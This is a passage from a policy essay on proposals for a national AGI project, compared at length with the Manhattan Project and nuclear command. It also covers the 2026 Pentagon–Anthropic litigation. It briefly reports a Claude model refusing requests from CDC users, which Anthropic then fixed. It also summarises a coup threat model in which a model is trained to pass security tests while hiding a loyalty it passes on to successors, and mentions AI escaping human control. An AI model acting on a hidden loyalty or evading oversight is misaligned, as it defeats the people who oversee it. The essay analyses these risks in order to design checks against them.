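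One exchange the authors had with the department supports that doubt. In December 2024, Energy Department staff told them that nobody could gather more than one gigawatt of electricity at a single site within the next couple of years. People in the industry told them that three to five gigawatts was possible with large gas turbines. The authors guess that the officials had considered only low-carbon sources, in which case they had mistaken the department's policy for a physical limit.

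They therefore recommend a public-private partnership in which the labs would build the models and the government would supervise at a high level, while closely watching security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Before an earlier Gladstone report in March 2024, one researcher had privately urged Jeremie Harris to recommend nationalising the labs. The authors considered that extreme at the time, and in 2025 they still decline to choose a particular legal structure. In the Manhattan Project, companies also operated under government supervision, but the Army's authority came from government ownership, which this arrangement lacks.

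The project would also rely on private money in a way the atomic bomb project of the 1940s did not. Its cost is expected to exceed what Congress would readily appropriate, so under the proposal existing investors would keep paying for more capable models in exchange for profits from any model the project can safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. This is practical, but it would give investors a financial interest in declaring a model safe to sell, which the wartime contractors did not have because they could not sell plutonium.

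For the government's share, Harris and Harris suggest "no-year" funding, which an agency can keep if it has not spent it by the end of the fiscal year. This is meant to protect the project from regular delays in the federal budget. They acknowledge that Congress would surrender some of its power over the budget. That power includes the annual vote, which Albert Engel used to put pressure on the War Department in 1945.

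#### The president's part

The paper calls for presidential action mainly to get data centres built. It suggests using Title III of the Defense Production Act to exempt secure AI sites and their power plants from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews. It also calls for strict limits on lawsuits against these projects and faster court decisions. Title III mostly provides loans, purchases and other incentives for domestic production, so it is a doubtful basis for waiving an environmental law. A White House official with experience of such orders warned that opponents could challenge them in court.

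These requests resemble the wartime priority ratings, and they would matter even if no national project followed. A president who used an emergency production law to shorten reviews and lawsuits would give courts and local opponents less time to act, on the argument that a race with China allows no delay.

Harris and Harris recognise the danger of concentrated command more clearly than Aschenbrenner or the commission. They warn that a political appointee in charge of a superintelligence project might wield more power than any leader in history, and they want checks in place before the technology arrives. They hope for mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" that would stop any single person from using superintelligence unchecked. But that chain restrains officers, not the president, so it offers no model for checking the person at the top.

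They also cite nuclear predelegation as a current practice, although it appears to have ended in 1992, and suggest that cyber operators might need similar freedom in narrowly defined cases. The nuclear permissions lasted for decades, so similar ones for AI might also be hard to withdraw.

The plan's urgency came from forecasts inside the labs. Researchers there told its authors in early 2025 that AI agents would be able to do most software engineering within a year, and that AI already wrote up to half of one lab's code. They were broadly right about the direction and pace, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. The plan is less convincing on China. It suggests that a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure could be the first decisive move in a national superintelligence strategy, but data centres also serve banks, factories and shopping sites, so the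 spending alone does not show its purpose.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a programme in the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the department information that could include their code, training data and model weights. No one could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

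The department's testers would look for dangers including weapons development, threats to critical infrastructure and behaviour that escapes human control. Some of the testing would be classified. Within about a year, the secretary of energy would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight.

The bill would have the department study nationalisation but would not authorise the government to take over any company. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, and the senators expressly include potential nationalisation among them. A later Congress would have to decide on any takeover, choosing from options that the executive branch had written.

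The Energy Department is an heir of the AEC and still runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Hawley and Blumenthal would use its classified facilities and give it some of the AEC's power to refuse permission, but they would not repeat the wartime rush to build. Companies would still own and pay for their models but would need the government's approval to release them. Those decisions would fall to a cabinet secretary, who has less protection from dismissal by the president than the AEC's commissioners had.

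The bill alone would have the Energy Department judge AI's safety without also promoting AI, which would avoid the AEC's conflict between those two jobs. But two months after the senators introduced it, President Trump gave the same department a large AI programme to promote.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, comparing it in the order to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He had already used the comparison that March in a letter to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, crediting the wartime project with powering the atomic era. The letter appears in the White House's *A New Golden Age*, a report on science policy that Kratsios submitted in July 2026.

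The order aims to speed up scientific research with AI, a much narrower goal than building AGI. It directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, the government's scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, and laboratories where robots can run experiments. Researchers would use this platform to work on problems in areas such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials, semiconductors and quantum computing. The order gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 problems and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

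The secretary of energy is responsible for the work and must report progress to the president each year. The president's science adviser provides overall leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Congress is involved mainly through the budget, because an executive order cannot create money and this one depends on appropriations. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million in early investments, much less than a single large commercial data centre costs.

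That month 24 organisations signed agreements to collaborate, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies offer tools, computing and expertise, but the agreements do not give the government ownership of their models. The order requires the department to set rules for ownership, licensing and trade secrets in joint work. Under the Genesis Mission, the government has to negotiate over the ownership of inventions, whereas in the 1940s it normally owned what its contractors invented.

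The mission involves Energy Department laboratories that helped build the bomb, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Some of the laboratories' data and research are classified, so the platform has to protect secrets. But the department publicly announced the programme, its partners and its early spending, and outside scientists are supposed to take part. No general controls the whole programme, and the participating companies compete with one another for customers and staff.

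The Genesis Mission also has a weaker legal basis than the AEC, which Congress established by statute. Trump created the mission by an executive order that a later president could revoke.

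## Checks proposed for a national AGI project, and objections to having one

Taking a finished AGI away from the people who controlled it might be much harder than revoking an executive order. A national project would put the strongest AI under one chain of command, and companies and legislatures might then have nothing comparable to use against whoever headed it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the larger possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough.

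President Trump has shown little interest in outside checks. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The post, printed in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. It was his third rejection of new AI safety rules in three days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). Trump was arguing against regulation, not proposing a national project, but a project run on his principle would have no safeguard except the character of the person in charge.

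### How AI could replace the people who refuse orders

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this worry into a detailed argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that a would-be dictator needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the government running. These people can refuse, leak the plan or stay at home, but sufficiently capable AI could do their jobs instead.

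Leaders would have ordinary reasons to replace people with AI systems, which might be cheaper and faster. An army that kept humans in every post might also lose to one that did not. But each replacement would remove somebody who might have refused an illegal order. If the AI systems obeyed only the president, or only a general, that leader would no longer need human supporters.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI project could train a model to pass every security test and behave normally for years, then act for him when he needed it. Because AI systems help to build their successors, one generation could pass a hidden loyalty on to the next. Even without hidden loyalties, a few people could keep the best models for themselves, which would give them the equivalent of a large expert staff working on hacking, weapons and political strategy that their opponents lacked.

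The argument is weakest on physical force. No army can yet replace its soldiers with machines, and doing so would take years of spending that Congress would have to approve. The argument is more convincing about the project's own staff, since AI is already taking over work from the engineers who would be best placed to notice a hidden loyalty.

Scarry is right that very few people can carry out a nuclear launch, but crews still have to turn the keys. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) contrasts nuclear weapons, which need people to operate them, with a superintelligence, which could act by itself.

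Nuclear weapons are also of little use in governing a country. A president cannot use a warhead to collect taxes, read citizens' messages or break a strike, which helps explain how sole authority has coexisted with elections and a free press for eighty years. AI, however, can do much administrative and police work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". One person's control of advanced AI could therefore be more dangerous to their own country than control of nuclear weapons has been, even if the AI never killed anyone.

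### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar's best guess was that merging Western countries' AGI development would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They were very unsure of this, and thought that nobody should be confident of the opposite either.

Competition may push companies to neglect safety, and a merger would remove that pressure between Western firms. Regulation could reduce it too, and competition has some benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing might lengthen the American lead, which would give the United States time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own programmes in response, or blockade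 Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. A government that set up the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

Security involves a similar trade-off. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would attract more determined spies. A large enough project might even have more staff and buildings to guard than several smaller ones combined. Harris and Harris treat security as the main reason for government involvement. Forethought answers that the government could help several companies protect themselves, or require them to, although Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that they are not security experts. The Manhattan Project's record suggests that secrets would be hard to keep under either plan. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying that even an AI project as well guarded as Los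 Alamos would leak its key ideas. Its rivals would stay close behind, leaving little of the extra time for safety that a lead is supposed to provide.

Davidson and Hadshar were more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitors with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would also have no commercial need to sell its best models, so everyone else would have only weaker ones. And because a president has limited time, one project would probably work more closely with the White House than any of several could. Rules could reduce these effects, for example by letting private companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. But a powerful project could abandon such rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling its models to survive.

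The government might create a monopoly without nationalising anything. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and services. A president who sent most of the advanced computing to one project would in effect ban the largest training runs everywhere else. It is disputed whether the Act could be used this way in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

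Some people support centralisation because they think it will happen anyway and would rather plan it well. Forethought replies that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and still cover their costs. A company that automated its research might still leave everyone else behind. To prevent that, Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. This would limit the leader's advantage, but it would also give thieves more places to steal weights from.

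A simple argument for a single project is that every extra project is another chance for somebody to lose control of a dangerous AI. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Somebody who thinks the risk is much higher could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer a single project.

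### Sabotage and war

Katzke and Futerman object to the race itself. They accept, for the sake of argument, its supporters' assumptions that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that rival governments know this. To be decisive, the advantage would have to overcome a nuclear deterrent. China and Russia would then have reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack its data centres or chip factories before it was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. Good security would stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the project's work, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

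Katzke and Futerman add that a state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI, because a race leaves less time for safety work. If it kept control, the few people in charge would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In their illustrative figures, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

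The result depends heavily on the winner's payoff of 2. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they think even the winner would face war, an uncontrolled AI or the end of its democracy. Someone who expected the winner to escape these dangers might put the payoff above 10. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing, whatever the other does.

Restraint also requires each state to be able to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that checking would be harder than it is for nuclear technology, since inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a data centre contains no physical trace of whether its computations were permitted. That seems right for ordinary inspections, so an agreement would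 probably need new technology, such as controls built into the chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance in AI, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They say AI powers already face this situation. Rivals would be in danger if the project lost control of its AI, and at the project's mercy otherwise. As one precedent, they cite the early 1960s, when the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But it did not attack, so governments do not always act on such fears.

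Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the threat of sabotage from leading to war. They recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Gladstone AI's plan also includes a remote site, but because the plan relies on secrecy, China would not get the reassurance that openness is meant to give.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, although American officials describe a race. They warn that an American sprint could provoke China. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces. But a government that wrongly feared a disarming attack might still fire first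 in a crisis.

If Fearon is right, winning the race is worth less than its supporters think. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that nuclear arsenals might remain an effective deterrent because warheads are simple, the weapons are not networked, and submarines are hard to hear through churning seawater. The winner could then do better in proxy wars but could not dictate to other nuclear powers. They also see a risk to the president's sole authority to launch. An enemy with AI-guided drones could try to disable the American deterrent by assassinating the president, and the government might respond by giving more people the power to launch. That would revive something like Eisenhower's predelegation and increase the danger of an unauthorised attack. Nuclear deterrence restrains foreign governments, so it would not protect Americans from their own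 government.

Supporters of a national project reply that China will pursue superintelligence whatever the United States does, and that a comfortable lead would allow a pause for safety. Harris and Harris expect retaliation in any case. These replies are partly convincing, because private data centres are targets too and may be easier to attack. The danger comes from trying to dominate, whoever owns the computers, so the risk of sabotage is a good reason to avoid a race but a weaker reason to prefer several companies to one government project. Sharing the project with other countries might reduce their motive to attack it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) examines that option, under which the main question about control would be which countries command the AI rather than which official does.

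### Safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has already put AGI development under its direct control, and proposes seven features to make the project safer. She takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but does not report how many people she interviewed or how far they agreed. The features are therefore informed proposals rather than a measure of expert opinion.

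One proposed check would require technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which the government set up in 1959 to rush critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to under one. Employees who thought the project was taking a dangerous course could have someone else present their case to a panel so that they stayed anonymous.

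Her pause rules would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota plant can pull a cord to stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order an immediate halt without anyone else's approval, but would have to give the order to a designated person on site because the computers would be cut off from outside networks.

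The most important proposed check is a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would create. Before training a large model, using it inside the project or giving it access to more systems, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low. Each step would need approval from a supermajority of the board.

The remaining features support the board. Internal auditors would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. An office outside the research teams would track China's progress and plan for crises, including an attempted coup by people inside the project. It would be separate to keep researchers from exaggerating the foreign threat to justify going faster. Another group would develop ways to verify international agreements.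 The project would also limit how far AI could speed up its own research, because work that went 30 times faster might need 30 times as many hours of human review.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let one person stop the project but require many to agree before it continued, a considerable improvement on nuclear sole authority, which lets one person start something irreversible. But her board would judge only technical safety, and she leaves the strategic use of AI to other parts of government. A model that worked perfectly and carried out a president's order to spy on political opponents could pass every checkpoint. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left a similar gap between making bombs and using them. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges the danger of concentrated power but treats it as outside her subject.

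Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025. If the board did its job, it would probably have to stop the project for long periods. A president who had started the project to win a race would then be tempted to replace the board's members or ask Congress to weaken the board, so the rules on dismissal, which she does not specify, would matter as much as the supermajority.

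### Checks adapted from nuclear institutions

Hastings-Woodhouse considers three nuclear models for her board. The wartime Interim Committee could only advise. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's weapons plants, has up to five expert members, no more than three from one party. The department must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closest match because it makes binding rules. She does not use the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or the Atomic Energy Commission as models, although each had a power her board would lack.

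The JCAE could find out what the executive was doing while there was still time to object. To do the same for an AGI project, a similar committee's staff would have to see not only budgets and construction plans but also who could use the strongest models and what those people had asked them to do. Congress could also revive the JCAE's waiting periods, such as by requiring 30 days' notice before the project gave a model access to military systems. Because of the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling, the committee could no longer block the step by a simple vote, but Congress would have time to pass a law or cut off funds. If the committee's members were eager to beat China, they would probably use that time no better than the JCAE's enthusiasts did.

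The AEC's most useful check was custody of the bombs. A civilian commission could likewise hold the model weights and let other agencies use the model only on the commission's own computers. This would be stronger than custody of a bomb in one way, because the commission could monitor every request and cut off an agency that misused the model. But if the military ever obtained the weights, it could copy them, and the commission could never be sure of recovering every copy. The 1946 Act left transfers of bombs to the president alone, so a law on AI would have to require someone else's consent as well for any transfer of weights.

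Requiring approval from more than one person is harder to adapt to AI. A nuclear launch is a single event, while officials might give an AI thousands of instructions a day, too many to countersign. The requirement could cover just a few decisions, such as changing the rules a model follows or removing its safeguards. Hatz mentions a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Under such a scheme, a model might run without its usual restrictions only after several people had entered their codes. The nuclear locks do not restrain the president, and an AI version would do so only if some of the codes belonged to people the president could not dismiss.

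The last kind of check would be built into the AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts to test them for secret loyalties. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. The nuclear counterpart is an officer's duty to refuse an illegal order, but an AI that had read the messages and helped draft the plans would often know much more than a missile crew.

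Limits trained into a model last only until someone retrains it to ignore them, so the person they are meant to restrain must not control its training. They also require the model to follow its rules reliably, and a model that wrongly refused lawful orders would also be dangerous. Even if the training worked, a president would have to accept that the model, or the company that trained it, could refuse an order from the commander in chief.

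## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use, 2026

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused terms set by the Pentagon, and President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using its products. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company would not agree to the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. Some of the Pentagon's supporters compared Anthropic to a private company that builds nuclear weapons and then tries to dictate how the government uses them. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's response.

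### The demand for "any lawful use"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (N.D. Cal. 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, and neither side contested most of its facts. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had trusted Anthropic before the dispute. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It used Claude Gov, a version of Claude built for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited the two uses in dispute.

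That policy was only a promise in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. But the company also trains its models to follow certain values, and a model may decline a task even if the contract allows it. The two courts later disagreed over how much this mattered.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

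Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI lets the government do things existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful but still abusive. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

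Michael had a practical objection. By his account, Anthropic's negotiators said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it is a serious problem, because a commander cannot wait for a supplier's permission during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond the usage policy.

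### The ultimatum and the orders

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

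Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, Trump announced on social media that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and similar users would have six months to phase it out. He threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" against the company, with civil and criminal consequences, if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted an order to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban covered even work unrelated to a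 company's military contracts, such as using Claude to write advertisements.

Agencies began to comply within hours. The State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS". Two agencies descended from the Atomic Energy Commission also complied. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that relied on it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

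The formal justification came after the announcements. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from that agency's contracts and the subcontracts under them.

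The statutes define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Section 4713 covers similar acts by "any person" and uses "manipulate" instead of "subvert". An American company with no hostile purpose fits Section 4713's definition more easily than Section 3252's.

Under either law, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Section 4713 requires the agency to notify the supplier and hear its response before excluding it, but the agency head can postpone this for an urgent national security reason.

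Disputes under the two laws also go to different courts. A company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed a case there on 9 March and challenged the section 3252 designation in an ordinary trial court in California the same day.

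### The judgment in California

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's directive, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. On 27 August Lin gave judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

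Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology when they announced the measures, and Michael's memorandum listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company had become a greater risk. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for years without any official calling them a security risk. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the government's lawyers also said Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk.

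The government has more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer than when it acts as a sovereign. Lin held that it had acted as a sovereign here, because it tried to control private dealings unrelated to its own purchases. At the hearing, she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

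Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. A response might have helped, because Michael's main fear was mistaken. He had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later stopped defending that claim and argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

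Lin read section 3252 as applying to covert sabotage, but not to a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped important steps. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none discussed milder measures. The government conceded that no law allowed him to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

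Lin thought officials' later conduct also undermined their stated fear. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. This is good evidence that officials did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur, but weaker evidence about the original disagreement, since a government might want a company's help with cybersecurity and still distrust its limits on weapons.

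### The separation-of-powers claim

Anthropic lost the claim that bears most directly on presidential power. It argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution authorized Trump to order every agency to stop using its technology. The main precedent was *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War.

Lin ruled that Anthropic had not done enough to prove its case. It had cited four procurement statutes in passing but had not sued under any of them. The Supreme Court has held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Its brief reference to Congress's spending power did not show that Trump lacked any constitutional authority of his own.

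The judge left open whether the president has the power to ban a company from the whole government, and relied on other grounds to block the agencies from carrying out the directive. Her ruling therefore protects strongly against a president who publicly punishes a critic, but much less against one who orders the same ban quietly, offers a plausible security reason and lets the company respond first.

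### The D.C. Circuit

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case continued. They thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", meaning the war with Iran (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

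At the hearing on 19 May, two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and called the Pentagon's decision a "spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

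The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim because, in his view, the Pentagon acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

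The decision depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took the word to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, without implying a bad motive. Under that reading, a supplier's actions can make it a risk whatever its reasons. Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deception by "nefarious actors". She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

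The courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently, but they also weighed the same events differently. In Lin's account, the overseas incident that worried Katsas was a comment one unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin also examined a case where Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

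Katsas is right that a military buyer has reason to worry about software trained on its maker's values. But that worry would justify careful testing of every supplier's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other company's opaque model. The worry therefore does not explain why the government treated only Anthropic as a threat. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in refusing the "any lawful use" clause. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude for that reason, but they disagreed about whether it could also use a national security law to keep Claude out of its contractors' work.

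Because the rulings concern different statutes, both can stand. Other agencies may use Claude, while the Pentagon can exclude it from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not taken the case by 20 November, when he made that prediction.

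### The comparison with a private maker of nuclear weapons

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made the best-known nuclear argument against Anthropic. He claimed that no state would let a private company that made nuclear weapons dictate terms to it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a version of the same argument. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argued that elected government, rather than corporate executives, should control the military, which does not depend on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

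The argument has force. The Manhattan Project's contractors had no say in how the Army used the bomb. If one company held the only superintelligence, its usage policy could decide matters of war and peace for a country that had never elected the company's chief executive. Agreeing with Anthropic's two restrictions does not answer the argument, because another company might impose much worse ones.

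One reply is that the government controls nuclear weapons under laws that Congress passed, beginning with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. No similar law gives the government control of AI models. When Congress passed section 3252, it was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Thompson may be right about what a state would do with a private bomb-maker, but the executive may still need new legislation to do it.

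The executive took control of atomic energy first, through the Manhattan Project, and Congress approved later with the Atomic Energy Act. But the Army had control because the government owned the plants. When DuPont left Hanford, the government did not forbid other American companies to do business with it.

Another reply is that the government singled out one company. The 1946 Act applied to everyone who had fissionable material. The "any lawful use" policy was also general, but the government-wide ban applied only to Anthropic. If private control of powerful AI were as intolerable as private control of a bomb, the government would have had the same reason to act against companies that accepted its terms, since they still owned their models and could refuse later. Hegseth's remark about his many other suppliers also weakens the comparison, because a company can veto a military decision only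 if the military cannot get what it needs elsewhere. Thompson's argument would be much stronger if one developer moved far ahead of the others.

### From the state to the president

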